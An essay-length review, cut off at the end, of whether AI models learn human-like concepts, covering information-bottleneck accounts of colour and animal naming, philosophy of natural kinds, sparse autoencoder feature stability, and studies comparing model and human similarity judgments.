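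| Categories | Bits kept | Bits predicted | Score if *β* = 3 | Score if *β* = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One category for everything | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Birds / mammals | 1 | 1 | −2 | −7 |
| Swimmers / the rest | 1 | 0.19 | 0.43 | −0.51 |
| Four separate animals | 2 | 1.19 | −1.57 | −7.51 |

A learner should use the categories with the lowest score. With a *β* of 3, these are "bird" and "mammal". With a *β* of 8, the learner should tell all four animals apart, though it can still recover "bird". The preferred categories change at a *β* of about 5.3, where 0.19 bits of prediction are worth one bit of memory. These figures leave out the full method's option of letting an item belong partly to several categories.

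Now suppose the learner needs to predict only whether an animal will be near water. Dividing birds from mammals then uses one bit of memory and does not help with the prediction. When *β* is above 5.3, the best categories are swimmers and non-swimmers, and no further increase in *β* restores "bird", because the extra memory would not improve the predictions. In this example, capacity affects how fine the categories are, while purpose affects where their boundaries fall. More powerful hardware alone would therefore not lead a learner with different purposes to human boundaries.

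### The test on colour names

Zaslavsky, Kemp and colleagues argued in *Efficient compression in color naming and its evolution* (2018) that colour vocabularies balance complexity against accuracy in this way. Their companion paper, *Efficient human-like semantic representations via the Information Bottleneck principle* (2018), describes a test on 110 languages of non-industrialised societies and on American English, using the names speakers had given to 330 coloured chips. In the model, a speaker chooses a word for the colour they have in mind, and a listener guesses the colour from the word. The researchers placed the colours in CIELAB, the space that approximates human colour vision, and calculated the best set of colour words for each value of *β*.

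The real languages were close to these ideal ones, with an average shortfall of 0.18, compared with 0.70 under an alternative model that measured complexity by the number of common colour words. The boundaries between colour categories were also in similar places in the real and ideal systems. As *β* rises, new colour categories appear suddenly, and small differences in *β* explain much of the variation across languages.

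This is good evidence that a shared problem can produce shared boundaries. Languages seem to differ largely in how finely they divide colours, and once that is set, the objective predicts much of where the boundaries fall. But the problem these languages share depends on human vision and human needs. CIELAB models human colour vision, and the researchers used the naming data to estimate how often people need to mention each colour (the results held for languages left out of that estimate). A learner that saw through an infrared camera would apply the same formula to different inputs.

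Averaging across speakers also hides how much colour terms vary within a language. *Hadza Color Terms Are Sparse, Diverse, and Distributed* reports that the average speaker among the Hadza, hunter-gatherers in Tanzania, named only about 12 of 23 coloured tiles, and that each tile received about eight different names across speakers. Even so, 74% of the groups of tiles that a speaker gave the same name fell entirely within a single colour category found across the world's languages. The speakers seem to agree on boundaries despite large differences in vocabulary, although a small group of tiles fits inside one category more easily than a large one.

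Containers are a harder test because Malt had found that languages name them so differently. *Semantic categories of artifacts and animals reflect efficient coding* (Zaslavsky, Regier and colleagues, 2019) applied the method to 192 household containers, comparing Dutch and French naming with 10,000 altered versions of each language that kept the pattern of words but shuffled the containers. Each real language was more efficient than all of its altered versions. Yet French distinguishes a *bouteille* from a *flacon*, both kinds of bottle, and Dutch has no matching distinction, even though the ideal systems for both languages include it. Efficiency can therefore rule out most ways of naming containers and still leave more than one possible.

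In *Communicating artificial neural networks develop efficient color-naming systems*, Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2021) had networks play a game in which one network communicates a colour to another. The vocabularies that emerged balanced complexity and accuracy much as human languages do, but this depended on the symbols being discrete. A network's internal vectors, however, can vary continuously. The pressure that produces human-like words may therefore leave the representations behind them divided much more finely, or not divided at all.

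A naming system can also balance simplicity and accuracy well without dividing colours quite as people do. *Cultural evolution via iterated learning and communication explains efficient color naming systems* (Carlsson, Dubhashi and Regier, 2023) reports that networks arrived at efficient, human-like colour systems when they both communicated and learned their words from earlier generations of networks. Either process alone gave that result less clearly. How words pass from one learner to the next seems to influence where the boundaries between colours end up.

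### Whether nature supplies the boundaries

The philosopher Nelson Goodman gave a reason to doubt that observation alone can tell a learner which categories to use. He invented the word "grue", which applies to green things that someone examines before a certain date, say 2100, and to blue things that nobody examines before then. Every emerald that anyone has examined so far is both green and grue. Someone who expects all emeralds to be green and someone who expects them all to be grue would disagree about the colour of emeralds first examined in 2101, and no evidence available today favours "green". Goodman thought people prefer "green" because they have long used it in predictions. A learner with a different history might be in the habit of using different categories.

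W. V. Quine's essay *Natural Kinds* (1969) argues that people are born with a sense of which things are alike, and that natural selection favoured a sense that led to successful predictions. This ties human similarity judgments to the world, at least where survival depended on them. But Quine also argued that science gradually revises these judgments. For example, zoologists class the marsupial mouse with the kangaroo, even though it looks more like an ordinary mouse. If Quine is right, the similarity table itself changes as knowledge grows, which is a further problem for deriving permanent categories from it.

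Richard Boyd's account of natural kinds is more favorable to premise 3. He argued that a natural kind is a cluster of properties that some mechanism holds together. Members of a species, for example, resemble one another because they inherit their features and breed with one another. The edges of a cluster can be blurred without being arbitrary, and any observer who needs to predict how animals behave has reason to notice the cluster. But inheritance produces such clusters at the level of sparrows, of birds and of vertebrates, so Boyd's account still leaves open how finely to divide animals into kinds.

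John Dupré accepts that good classifications follow real similarities, but denies that any one classification is privileged over all others. Botanists long placed garlic and onions in the lily family because of the structure of their flowers, but gardeners do not count them as lilies. Both group plants by features the plants really have, but neither grouping would suit the other's purposes. If Dupré is right, a model could represent everything about plants accurately and still not group them as a gardener does.

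Boyd's mechanisms and most human purposes group birds in the same way, so it hardly matters which of the two defines "bird". It does matter for "weed", because people define a weed as a plant growing where they don't want it.

### What people agree on about living things

The best evidence that nature supplies some boundaries comes from folk biology, the way people without scientific training classify plants and animals. The anthropologist Brent Berlin found that societies with unrelated languages recognise many of the same groups, especially at about the level of the genus, such as oak or maple. According to Berlin, the first plant names to develop in a language are usually at this level. Scott Atran and his colleagues found that the Itzaj Maya of Guatemala and students in Michigan arranged their local mammals in broadly similar family trees, and that both trees resembled the scientific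 one.

Cecil Brown surveyed the broader animal categories of 144 languages and proposed that languages first add words for fish, birds and snakes, and later add words for mammals and for "wugs", his term for worms and small insects together. In the animal half of their 2019 study, Zaslavsky and colleagues tried to derive such a sequence from the information bottleneck, using 757 features that Dutch speakers had associated with 113 animals. As the number of categories rose to four, the best systems separated fish, then wugs, and then birds from mammals. The overall pattern resembled Brown's, but wugs appeared earlier than in his sequence and there was no category for snakes.

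This evidence has limits even for biology. Critics considered much of Brown's data too imprecise, and the Dutch features may reflect a Western view of animals. Rosch and colleagues complained that anthropologists often cited only a few correlated attributes as evidence that a group was natural. The results also differ in how specific the groups are, since Berlin's were at the level of oak while American students stopped at tree. Being a tree is also weak evidence of common descent, because plants evolved into trees many times in separate families.

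A deeper problem with using folk biology to predict machines is that the Itzaj and the Michigan students, though they live very differently, have the same kind of eyes and similar bodies, and are all much larger than a beetle. Their agreement could come from the animals, from what people have in common, or from both. The agreement does show that culture and language don't decide everything, which was once a serious possibility.

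### One best abstraction or several useful ones

In a discussion of Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis, John Maxwell distinguished two claims. The *unique abstraction* claim is that each part of the world has one definitive summary, on which people and machines will converge. The *useful abstraction* claim is that good summaries are few enough that a machine that learns many of them will probably learn the human ones too.

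Cultural differences count against there being a unique set of concepts. Polynesian sailors crossed the Pacific using navigational concepts that a modern navigator would struggle to follow, and both methods get a boat to its destination. The useful abstraction claim can accommodate this, because both kinds of navigator could be choosing from the same short list of useful abstractions, depending on their tools and training. People may also lack a concept that they could easily acquire. Those who have never encountered snow have no concept of it, but they would recognise it as a distinct kind of thing as soon as they saw some.

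The six animals show why the weaker claim is still useful. There are 203 ways to divide six things into groups, and nearly all of them fit the distance table poorly. Hardly anyone would put the hawk with the seal and the eagle with the otter, for example. A shared similarity structure therefore narrows the search for human concepts a great deal. Someone still has to find the right candidate and get the system to use it, which is practical only if few candidates remain, and nobody knows how many remain for a concept like "harm".

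### Features inside a network

Researchers face the same ambiguity when they look for concepts inside a network. One common tool, the sparse autoencoder, rewrites each of the network's vectors as a sum of a few entries from a long dictionary. Each entry, called a feature, is a direction in the network's space, and researchers hope it corresponds to something a person can name. They choose the size of the dictionary, and training sets its entries, starting from random values.

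The size of a sparse autoencoder's dictionary affects how finely it divides a network's representations into features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025), Leask and colleagues found that larger dictionaries contain some features with information that smaller ones miss. They also broke features down into simpler ones, for example splitting a feature for Einstein into features for scientists, Germany and famous people. There is no obvious reason to treat the features found at any one dictionary size as the network's own.

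Even dictionaries of the same size can differ. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained sparse autoencoders on the same model and data, changing only the random starting values. Autoencoders with about 131,000 features, trained on one part of Meta's language model Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of their features across runs. They found such differences in three language models, though one older type of autoencoder was more consistent. They concluded that the features are a useful way to break down a network's activity rather than a complete list of what the network "truly" uses.

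Rotating the axes of a graph changes every point's coordinates but not the distances between points, so a similarity table can't show which axes a network uses. Sparse autoencoders are trained to use few features at a time, which should favour some axes over others, but evidently this often doesn't single out one set.

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) estimated how likely each feature was to reappear in a separately trained autoencoder. The stable features carried most of the information needed to reconstruct the network's vectors and preserve its predictions. The unstable ones had little effect individually and mostly responded to rare details of spelling or wording. They differed from run to run but tended to lie in the same regions of the network's space, which each run seemed to describe with a different set of axes.

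These findings are about the tool, so a network might still have one true set of features that the tool recovers unreliably. The stable features are the best candidates for that set. But a feature can be stable without matching a human concept, and agreement on a region of the space doesn't determine how to divide that region.

### What models inherit from human language

Language models learn from text in which people name things, an advantage that the distance table leaves out. The essay *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* partly accepts the view that learning a human language means learning the kinds of thing that the language distinguishes. The information bottleneck makes this view plausible, because a language model has to predict where people write "bird". That category is therefore part of *Y*, regardless of why people draw its boundary where they do.

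This can work even for concepts not found in nature, such as the essay's example of the pawn in chess. Pawns can be pieces of wood, plastic or light on a screen, with nothing in common except the rules for moving them, so nobody would invent the category before inventing the game. A model can still learn it by reading enough about chess. Vision models trained without captions have no such text to learn from, and their agreement with language models is mostly coarse.

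This reply is probably the strongest argument that today's models share human concepts, but on this account the models' convergence with one another is not further evidence that they do.

The inherited boundaries also vary with the language. A model that reads English and Chinese learns two ways of categorizing seats, and could keep both or blend them. Bilingual people blend their categories to some extent. Zaslavsky and colleagues found that Dutch and French naming were closer together among bilinguals than among people who spoke only one of the languages, and suggested that similar systems are easier to maintain. Human usage also changes over time, and *Reality and Practice* describes the geometry that models share as a snapshot of this changing practice.

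Using a word correctly doesn't show that a system relies on the concept for anything else. An atheist raised in a religious family may accurately predict what a priest will call a sin, but never use the concept when deciding what to do. Similarly, a language model could predict where people write "harmful" while planning its actions using other concepts.

### What a representation is about

A more basic objection to similarity tables concerns the content of a representation. In *The Concept of Representation in ML*, Landau and Keren (2026) draw on a problem that the philosopher Jerry Fodor raised. Suppose a state in someone's brain occurs whenever they see a dog, and also when they see a horse in bad light. It seems natural to say that the state represents a dog and that the horse causes a mistake. But if a state represents whatever it correlates with, then it represents "dog, or horse in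 bad light", and the person was never wrong. The state also correlates with the pattern of light on the retina, though people don't usually take their thoughts to be about that pattern.

Comparing models doesn't show which of their responses are errors. Two models could respond to the same dogs and the same badly lit horses and produce identical similarity tables, whether or not their responses to the horses were errors. Landau and Keren conclude that convergence is compatible with the modest claim that models develop similar useful structures, but doesn't establish what those structures represent.

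Landau and Keren look to function to explain what a state represents, since similarity structure alone does not settle it. According to one group of theories, a state represents a dog if its function is to help the system respond to dogs. Some versions explain that function by evolution, which would exclude language models. Landau and Keren prefer the philosopher Nicholas Shea's version, in which a state can also acquire a function through learning if it comes to contribute reliably to the system's success. What a state represents then depends partly on how later parts of the system use it.

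Gröger and colleagues found that part of the apparent agreement among larger models came from chance, and Landau and Keren also cite this finding as a practical sign of Fodor's problem. The connection is loose, because a statistical correction can remove accidental agreement, but Fodor's problem would remain even if two models agreed perfectly and not by chance.

The objection matters when a system makes an unexpected choice. If two models sort every case as people do, someone who needs the cases sorted can ignore it. But suppose a classifier labels an altered photograph of an apple "toaster". If its categories are judged by their function, the label is a mistake about apples, because training rewarded the classifier for labelling apples as people do. If they are judged by what they correlate with, the "toaster" category includes that photograph and there is no mistake. To find out what an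 internal state labelled "bird" does in a model, a researcher has to look beyond what activates it, for example by altering the state and checking which of the model's later answers about birds change.

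## How closely models match human categories and similarity judgments

Researchers can compare models with people directly by using data psychologists have already collected on which objects people find similar, how they categorize them, and which members of each category they find typical.

### From odd ones out to a similarity space

In the odd-one-out task, a person sees three objects and picks the one least like the other two. Nobody has to rate similarity with a number, so differences in how people use rating scales don't matter. Martin Hebart and his colleagues gave the task to 12,340 people online, using photographs of 1,854 objects from a collection called THINGS, and gathered 4.7 million answers. These answers cover less than half a percent of the about 1.06 billion possible triplets.

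A fitting procedure fills in the rest. It gives each object a short list of numbers, uses the lists to predict people's answers, and adjusts the numbers until the predictions are as good as possible. The similarity *S* of two objects is the dot product of their lists. Picking *a* as the odd one out amounts to judging *b* and *c* the most similar pair, so the predicted probability is

P(*a* is odd) = exp *S*(*b*, *c*) / [exp *S*(*a*, *b*) + exp *S*(*a*, *c*) + exp *S*(*b*, *c*)].

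Suppose each object has only two numbers, one for how animal-related it is and one for how transport-related. A dog gets (1.5, 0), a horse-drawn cart (0.8, 1.2) and a canoe (0, 1.5). The similarity is 1.2 for dog and cart, 1.8 for cart and canoe, and 0 for dog and canoe. The formula predicts that 58% of people will pick the dog as the odd one out, 32% the canoe and 10% the cart.

Hebart's version of the procedure allows no negative numbers and pushes most entries to zero, so each object has only a few properties, which a person can often name. *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition* (2026) lists 66 such dimensions behind human judgments. Some are categories, such as "food-related" and "animal-related", and others are visual properties, such as "red" and "circular or round". Several labels combine two ideas, as in "wood-related or brown" and "repetitive or spiky". Researchers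 add these labels afterwards, and the judgments alone may not show whether people were thinking of wood or of the colour.

People often disagree on this task. Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, took 1,000 triplets that 30 people had judged and compared each person's answer with the majority answer of the other 29. The two answers matched 67.8% of the time. This is the human ceiling, and random guessing gives 33.3%, so a model that matches people's answers 60% of the time is doing well.

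### Language models make similar choices

Researchers can get a model's odd-one-out choices by asking it or by computing them from its internal vectors. *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* uses the vectors for 20 million triplets, taking the dot product of each pair in a triplet and treating the object outside the most similar pair as the odd one out.

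Du, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, collected 4.7 million answers from models about the same 1,854 objects. According to Ramidi and Scharp, the models were ChatGPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0, which also takes images. Both are now early systems. Du and colleagues fitted a 66-dimensional space to the answers. The dimensions were stable and predicted the models' choices, and objects clustered in the space much as they do in the human one. People could also interpret the dimensions, for example as "animal-related" or "fine-grained pattern". Du and colleagues conclude that the models' representations share fundamental similarities with human ones but are not identical to them.

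This is good evidence of a match for everyday objects, though the models could have picked it up from human text.

Language models match people less closely on features that are hard to learn from text. In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) compared models with human ratings of about 4,442 words. Models that learned without sensory experience did not recover the features that depend on perceiving things and acting on them. In *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025), vectors from Meta's language model LLaMA3-70B predicted people's odd-one-out choices, though less well than the human ceiling of 67.7%, and diverged from people particularly on visual dimensions.

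Still, models can learn much of the structure of human similarity judgments from text. *Representations in vision and language converge in a shared, multidimensional space* found that people's similarity judgments about images and about language had much the same structure, and that models based on language models accounted for that structure best.

### What makes a language model's judgments human-like

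Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models*, examined what distinguishes the more human-like models. They tested 77 models with public weights and 100 million to 42 billion parameters on 128 of the THINGS objects. Each model answered 35,000 questions of the form "which is more similar to a lion, a banjo or a car?", a task closely related to the odd-one-out task. The researchers used the answers to build a 30-dimensional space for each model. They then rotated, scaled and shifted each space to fit the human one as closely as possible, and calculated how much of the variation in the human space it explained.

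Instruction tuning, which further trains a model to answer requests rather than only continue text, was the strongest predictor of a match. Models also tended to match better if some of their internal layers were wider or they could take in longer texts. The total number of parameters had no separate effect once the analysis included these factors. Repeating the study with 213 emotion words gave broadly similar results.

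Instruction tuning could help partly by making a model better at taking the test. A base model that doesn't stick to the question produces noisy answers, whatever its concepts are like. But Studdiford and colleagues found that tuning also drew members of a category closer together and moved different categories apart, which a reduction in noise alone wouldn't explain.

For a few families of models, the match could be measured after each stage of this later training. It improved when models learned to imitate example answers, and again when they learned which of two answers was preferable. Rewards for answers that a program can check, such as the solution to a mathematics problem, had a smaller effect. There were too few such models for firm conclusions, but the pattern fits the idea that a model moves towards human concepts mainly when it learns, directly or indirectly, from people's judgments.

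Studdiford and colleagues found that training on images gave no advantage, and predicted a slightly worse match after allowing for the other factors. By contrast, Du and colleagues found image-capable models more consistent with people's choices, as Xinhua (2025) reported. But Studdiford and colleagues tested few such models and gave every model only the names of the objects, so the ability to process images had little chance to help.

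Human-likeness was related to ordinary test scores without following them closely.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with the human match |
|---|---|---|
| BIG-Bench Hard | varied difficult tasks | 0.74 |
| MMLU | broad knowledge | 0.71 |
| IFEval | following instructions | 0.68 |
| MuSR | multi-step reasoning | 0.36 |

Studdiford and colleagues added GPT-5.4, a much stronger model, for comparison. It scored 90.9 on BIG-Bench Hard, but several public models with far lower scores matched people better. FastText, a simple system that gives each word one fixed vector based on how people use it in text, also matched people notably well. If word statistics alone can produce much of the human similarity structure, finding that structure in a large language model is not evidence that the model has learned how the world is organised.

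Among the 128 objects, models also agreed with people more about furniture and containers than about animals and food, and more about typical members of a category than about unusual ones. The case for natural boundaries is strongest for animals, so a defender of natural abstractions would probably have predicted more agreement about animals than about furniture and containers.

### Boundaries without typicality

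*From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Soffer and colleagues, 2025) studied category boundaries and typicality using data from three classic 1970s studies, two by Rosch and one by Michael McCloskey and Sam Glucksberg. Together these cover 1,049 items in 34 categories, with people's ratings of how good an example each item is. The paper analyzed the internal vectors of more than 40 language models, which ruled out systems such as GPT-5 and Claude, whose vectors are not public.

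To test whether the models' category boundaries match human ones, the researchers sorted each model's vectors into clusters and compared these with the human categories. Their main score is 0 when two groupings overlap no more than chance predicts and 1 when they are identical. Every model scored above chance, with an average of about 0.45 for the models' initial vectors and about 0.55 at the best layer. BERT-large, an older model with only 340 million parameters, scored 0.60, matching or exceeding models a hundred times its size. Simple word vectors from the early 2010s did about as well as recent models.

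These scores show that models draw most category boundaries roughly where people do. Because the researchers set the number of clusters to match the number of human categories, the scores can't show whether models categorize at the same level of detail as people.

The models matched human judgments of typicality much less closely. Shani and colleagues measured how close each item's vector lies to the vector for its category's name, such as "robin" to "bird", and correlated this with people's typicality ratings. The correlation was 0.38 for BERT. For most models that generate text, the kind behind today's chatbots, it was below 0.15 in the starting vectors and usually weaker still at the layers that best separated categories.

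However, a model can have information about typicality that these distances don't reveal. *How Humans and LLMs Organize Conceptual Knowledge* (Pedrotti, Rambelli and colleagues, 2025) reviews earlier work with mixed results. One study tested how models handle statements such as "football is a sport" and found only modest correlations, between 0.24 and 0.41. In another, Heyman and Heyman (2024) asked ChatGPT how typical things are, and its ratings were comparable to those of human participants, at 0.60 to 0.64. A chatbot may well report that robins are typical birds, much as it can report any other fact about robins, even if "robin" is no closer than "penguin" to "bird" in its vectors.

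The reported fact might be enough for someone who gives a model instructions, but not for someone who infers concepts from its vectors. A researcher who assumes that the items furthest along the direction for "bird" are the clearest examples of birds would often be wrong.

### Whether human categories are inefficient

Shani and colleagues also compared how efficiently models and people group things. Their score adds the number of bits a grouping keeps about which item is which to the spread within groups, measured as the average squared distance between an item's vector and the centre of its group. Lower scores are better. The models' clusters scored better than the human categories for every number of clusters tested. The researchers infer that models compress aggressively, while people keep "inefficient" categories that preserve more meaning.

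To see what raises the score, suppose a model places four animals along a line, with the robin at 0, the penguin at 4, the seal at 5 and the otter at 6.

| Grouping | Bits kept | Spread | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| robin, penguin / seal, otter | 1.00 | 2.13 | 3.13 |
| robin / penguin, seal, otter | 0.81 | 0.50 | 1.31 |

The human grouping scores much worse because it puts the penguin with the distant robin and separates it from the nearby seal. But only the human grouping separates the animals that lay eggs from those that don't.

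The score doesn't measure this advantage. Shani and colleagues adapted it from the information bottleneck, but had no outside target for the categories to predict, so they used closeness within groups. Zaslavsky and colleagues did include a target, and found human naming close to the ideal. People's categories can therefore be inefficient summaries of a model's vectors and still be efficient for how people use them.

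The models' better score may also partly reflect how it was calculated. The clustering method that produced their groups minimises the same spread that the score penalises. Human categories don't come with vectors, so if the researchers measured the spread of those categories in a model's vector space, the comparison favoured the model.

Shani and colleagues suggest that the apparent waste in human categories helps people generalise flexibly and reason about causes. That is plausible, and psychologists have argued it on other grounds, but the study by Shani and colleagues didn't test it. They did find that models with more economical groupings scored no better on MMLU, so this kind of compression doesn't seem to improve ability. Some of the waste may serve no purpose. People keep old distinctions out of habit, and nobody designing categories from scratch would draw the boundary between fruit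 and vegetables where it is now.

### Kinds of dog and kinds of fir

The items in these studies are mostly everyday ones, such as chairs and robins. Pedrotti and colleagues studied more specific types. They gave 365 native Italian speakers the names of 187 everyday basic-level categories, such as "dog" or "pasta", and asked them to list as many types of each as they could. They kept the 1,696 types that at least 10% of participants had named. Even people's knowledge is uneven at this level. Some categories, such as dog and pasta, had 31 common types, while sunflower had one.

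They then gave the same task to eight models, the largest with 70 billion parameters, and found low agreement with people overall. Many of the types the models listed don't seem to exist, since they never appear in the very large collection of Italian web text that the researchers used to check them.

| | Share of listed types that were valid |
|---|---|
| Best model (Llama 3.1, 70 billion parameters) | 82% |
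| Average of all models | 67% |
| Food, average of all models | 85% |
| Plants, average of all models | 52% |

The invented types tend to follow the grammar of real ones. Italian has a "red fir" and a "Douglas fir", and the best model went on to list a "red California fir". From a five-armed candelabrum it got to one with thirteen arms. (Someone may of course own a thirteen-armed candelabrum. A phrase missing from the web is only rough evidence that the thing is missing from the world.)

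These models are small by current standards, and the larger ones made fewer such errors. The result is still a useful warning that finer categories don't necessarily reflect more detailed knowledge, because the models recombined words to divide "fir" into more kinds than their knowledge of firs supported.

### Matching ratings, mismatched relations

*Representational Similarity Alignment of Figurative Language in Humans and Large Language Models* (Bollepally, Yamauchi and colleagues, 2026) extends the comparison from physical objects to figurative language. In the study, 211 students and four language models were given 240 short sentences, including idioms, jokes, sarcasm and Gen Z slang such as "this food is gas" (meaning very good). Half were versions with the wording changed to spoil the expression, such as "eat the bullet" for "bite the bullet". There were 40 questions about each sentence,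 such as whether it was sarcastic or concerning, with answers on a scale from 1 to 10.

The researchers correlated models' average ratings with people's for each type of sentence, and also compared their similarity structures, using the distances between the sentences' 40 ratings. GPT-4 matched people best on both measures, with correlations of roughly 0.60 to 0.90 for the ratings and 0.50 to 0.85 for the structure. The similarity structure of Llama 3.2, a small model, hardly matched people's, with correlations between 0.10 and 0.35 for most sentence types and 0.007 for sarcasm.

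Bollepally and colleagues randomly split their human participants into two groups and found that the groups' similarity structures agreed with each other more than any model's agreed with people's. The size of the gap is unclear because the paper gives this human baseline as 0.95 or above in one passage and 0.75 to 0.85 in another.

They take the gap between the two measures as a sign that similar answers can come from different underlying representations, but averaging explains at least some of the gap. Suppose people rate three sentences 9, 9 and 3 for sarcasm, and a model rates them 9, 3 and 9. Both sets average 7, so they match perfectly by the first measure. But people find the first sentence most like the second, while the model finds it most like the third. The second measure picks up these disagreements about single sentences, which the first averages away. Both measures use the models'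 ratings, not their internal representations.

The study shows that a model can have the right general concept of sarcasm and still classify individual remarks differently than people do. A test of a model's concept of "harmful" would miss this kind of mismatch if it compared only averages.

### Vision models and the human hierarchy

Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025) provide the most informative comparison for vision in *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*. They collected new odd-one-out judgments on three kinds of image triplets. Some triplets showed three broadly different things, so people had to rely on very general similarities, such as being alive. Others showed three things from the same category, and the rest showed two from one category and one from another. The researchers tested several leading vision models, then trained them on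 human judgments and tested them again.

| Triplet | Match with people before | Match with people after | Agreement among people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three different categories | 36–57% | 66–69% | 62% |
| One category | 46–63% | 59–63% | 66% |
| Two from one category, one from another | 70–94% | up to 93% | 89% |

Before the extra training, most models handled category boundaries well, several about as well as people. They did much worse at judging how categories relate to one another. One image classifier scored 36% when comparing broadly different things, barely better than guessing. It placed lizards near some plants and fruits with a similar texture, colour or background, whereas people grouped lizards with other animals, including ones that look nothing like them.

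The usual training does little to make a classifier represent broad categories such as animals. A classifier can learn to tell lizards from iguanas and from cabbages without representing that lizards and iguanas are both animals. Muttenthaler and colleagues suspect that language models have a related weakness, because predicting the next word mostly means choosing among close candidates. Two of Google's models that handle both text and images, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, did only as well as the better vision models or slightly better.

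In these comparisons, models match people well on categories such as "bird" and "chair", which is about the level where the convergence experiments best supported agreement among models. The match is worse for broader categories such as "animal" and "living thing", and an instruction such as "do not harm animals" depends on such categories.

### What training on human judgments changes

Muttenthaler and colleagues had far too few human judgments to retrain a large model, so they generated simulated ones. They used a strong vision model as a teacher and fitted a transformation of its vectors to the THINGS judgments, including how divided people were over each triplet. The teacher's choices then matched people's 61.7% of the time, against a ceiling of 66.7%. The researchers used the teacher to label ten million new triplets of photographs and trained the other models to reproduce those labels.

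Such a transformation can change a model's neighbours without adding any information. Suppose a model describes things by two numbers, greenness and animal features, and gives a lizard (3, 1), a leaf (3, 0) and a dog (0, 1). Measured by the dot product, the lizard's similarity is 9 with the leaf and 1 with the dog. If we divide the first number by ten and triple the second, the similarity with the leaf falls to 0.09 and the similarity with the dog rises to 9. The original numbers already included what lizards and dogs have in common, but greenness had a larger effect on the similarity scores.

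The training moved the models' representations of images of related things closer together and those of unrelated things further apart. The models' uncertainty also came to match people's more closely. For triplets of broadly different things, the correlation between a model's uncertainty and how long people took to answer rose from almost zero to about 0.5. The trained models also passed the human score of 62% on these triplets. The correct answer is the one most people gave, so a model that has learned the majority view can score higher than a typical individual.

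The training also made the models much more similar to one another. Before it, models with different training objectives had dissimilar representations, and the classifiers differed most from the rest. Muttenthaler and colleagues attribute the increased similarity to all the models moving towards the human hierarchy. In this case we know that the models converged because they shared a human target, but someone who measured only their agreement, without knowing about the training, might have attributed it to the structure of the world.

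The result counts against the strong form of premise 3, on which convergence alone brings models to human concepts. Capable vision models had not learned the upper levels of the human hierarchy, and people had to supply them. The result fits a weaker version better. A modest set of human answers and a simple transformation were enough to bring the teacher model near the ceiling, which suggests that most of the information was already in the model but had too little weight.

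The retrained models also became better at ordinary tasks. They did better in 32 of 40 tests of recognising a category from a single labelled example, and they gained up to 9.5 percentage points on photographs that tend to fool classifiers. But people chose and labelled the categories in those tests, so a more human arrangement was likely to help. The gains therefore may not show that the human hierarchy is useful for dealing with the world in general. If it is, as a defender of convergence could argue, a better learner might find it unaided. Only new comparisons with people could show whether newer models have closed the gap without such training.

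### When the best fit is the wrong model

Other studies also commonly fit a transformation to human answers, but often for a different purpose, which is to find out which model is most like people. Avitan and Golan tested whether the method can identify that model. Because they couldn't know which model is really closest to people, they used models in place of people.

In one study, researchers fitted each of 20 vision models to 4.5 million human judgments. To test this method, they generated answers from one model in place of the human participants, with as much random variation as real people show, and fitted all 20 models to those answers from scratch. If the method works, the model that produced the answers should predict them best. They repeated the test with every model in turn and with data sets of many sizes.

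Even with millions of answers, the method picked the right model less than 80% of the time, though this was well above the 5% expected from a random pick. More data stopped helping at that point. The errors were systematic, since some models tended to win when they shouldn't and others tended to lose when they shouldn't.

The cause is the transformation's flexibility, which also helped in the lizard example. If a model represents each image with 1,000 numbers, its transformation has a million adjustable values, enough to substantially change which images it treats as similar. Models that began far apart can then make nearly the same predictions. Comparing the original vectors keeps the models distinct but predicts human judgments less well, and Avitan and Golan found no setting that avoids this trade-off.

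This weakens the suggestion that the hierarchy was already there in the teacher, because a flexible enough transformation may itself create some of that structure. It doesn't undermine the finding that vision models miss the human hierarchy, which came from untransformed vectors, or the improvement after training, which showed up on new judgments. Studdiford and colleagues only rotated, scaled and shifted each model's space, which leaves the relative distances between objects unchanged. However, their comparison and that of Du and colleagues used the models' answers, so they show how models judge similarity when asked, not what their internal vectors look like.

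### Similarity depends on the company

All of these methods assume a single human similarity structure, though people's judgments can change with context. *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* (Born, Neuhäuser et al., 2026) uses data in which people saw an image surrounded by eight others and chose the two most similar to it. The paper turns these choices into odd-one-out problems with the central image as context. One problem shows a dog, a horse-drawn cart and a canoe. A model that ignores context picks the dog as the odd one out, because the other two are vehicles. With a deer in the centre, people pick the canoe, because the other two pictures contain animals.

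The two-number example from earlier can reproduce this. If the deer doubles the weight of animal features and halves that of transport features, the similarity of dog and cart rises from 1.2 to 2.4, and that of cart and canoe falls from 1.8 to 0.9. The probability that the canoe is the odd one out then rises from 32% to 76%. Born and colleagues trained a network to make such adjustments for any context image. This improved the match with people's choices by up to 15% over a version without context, and it helped both the original models and those that Muttenthaler and colleagues had already trained on human judgments.

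Participants were told to compare everything with the central image, so it was bound to influence them. The study is therefore better evidence about how to model context than about how strongly context affects people who aren't told to use it. But the ordinary odd-one-out task also involves context, because each object is judged alongside two others. Some of the disagreement behind the 68% ceiling may arise because one person associates a cart with horses while another associates it with boats. A fixed table averages over these differences. A model could match that average closely and still fail to adjust to the situation as a person would, and most of the scores in these studies would not detect this failure.

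## Whether agreement with people falls as capability grows

Premise 4 rules out the possibility that models match human concepts well today but lose that match as they improve. The best-known conjecture against this premise comes from Chris Olah, who also led the work on universal features in vision networks. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, described it in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (2019) after long discussions with Olah. The post is Hubinger's interpretation, though Olah called it "pretty accurate" in a comment.

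### Olah's curve

The conjecture takes the form of a graph that plots how easily people can interpret a model against how powerful the model is.

| Model | Interpretability | Proposed reason |
|---|---|---|
| Very simple | High | It has few parts, each with a plain meaning |
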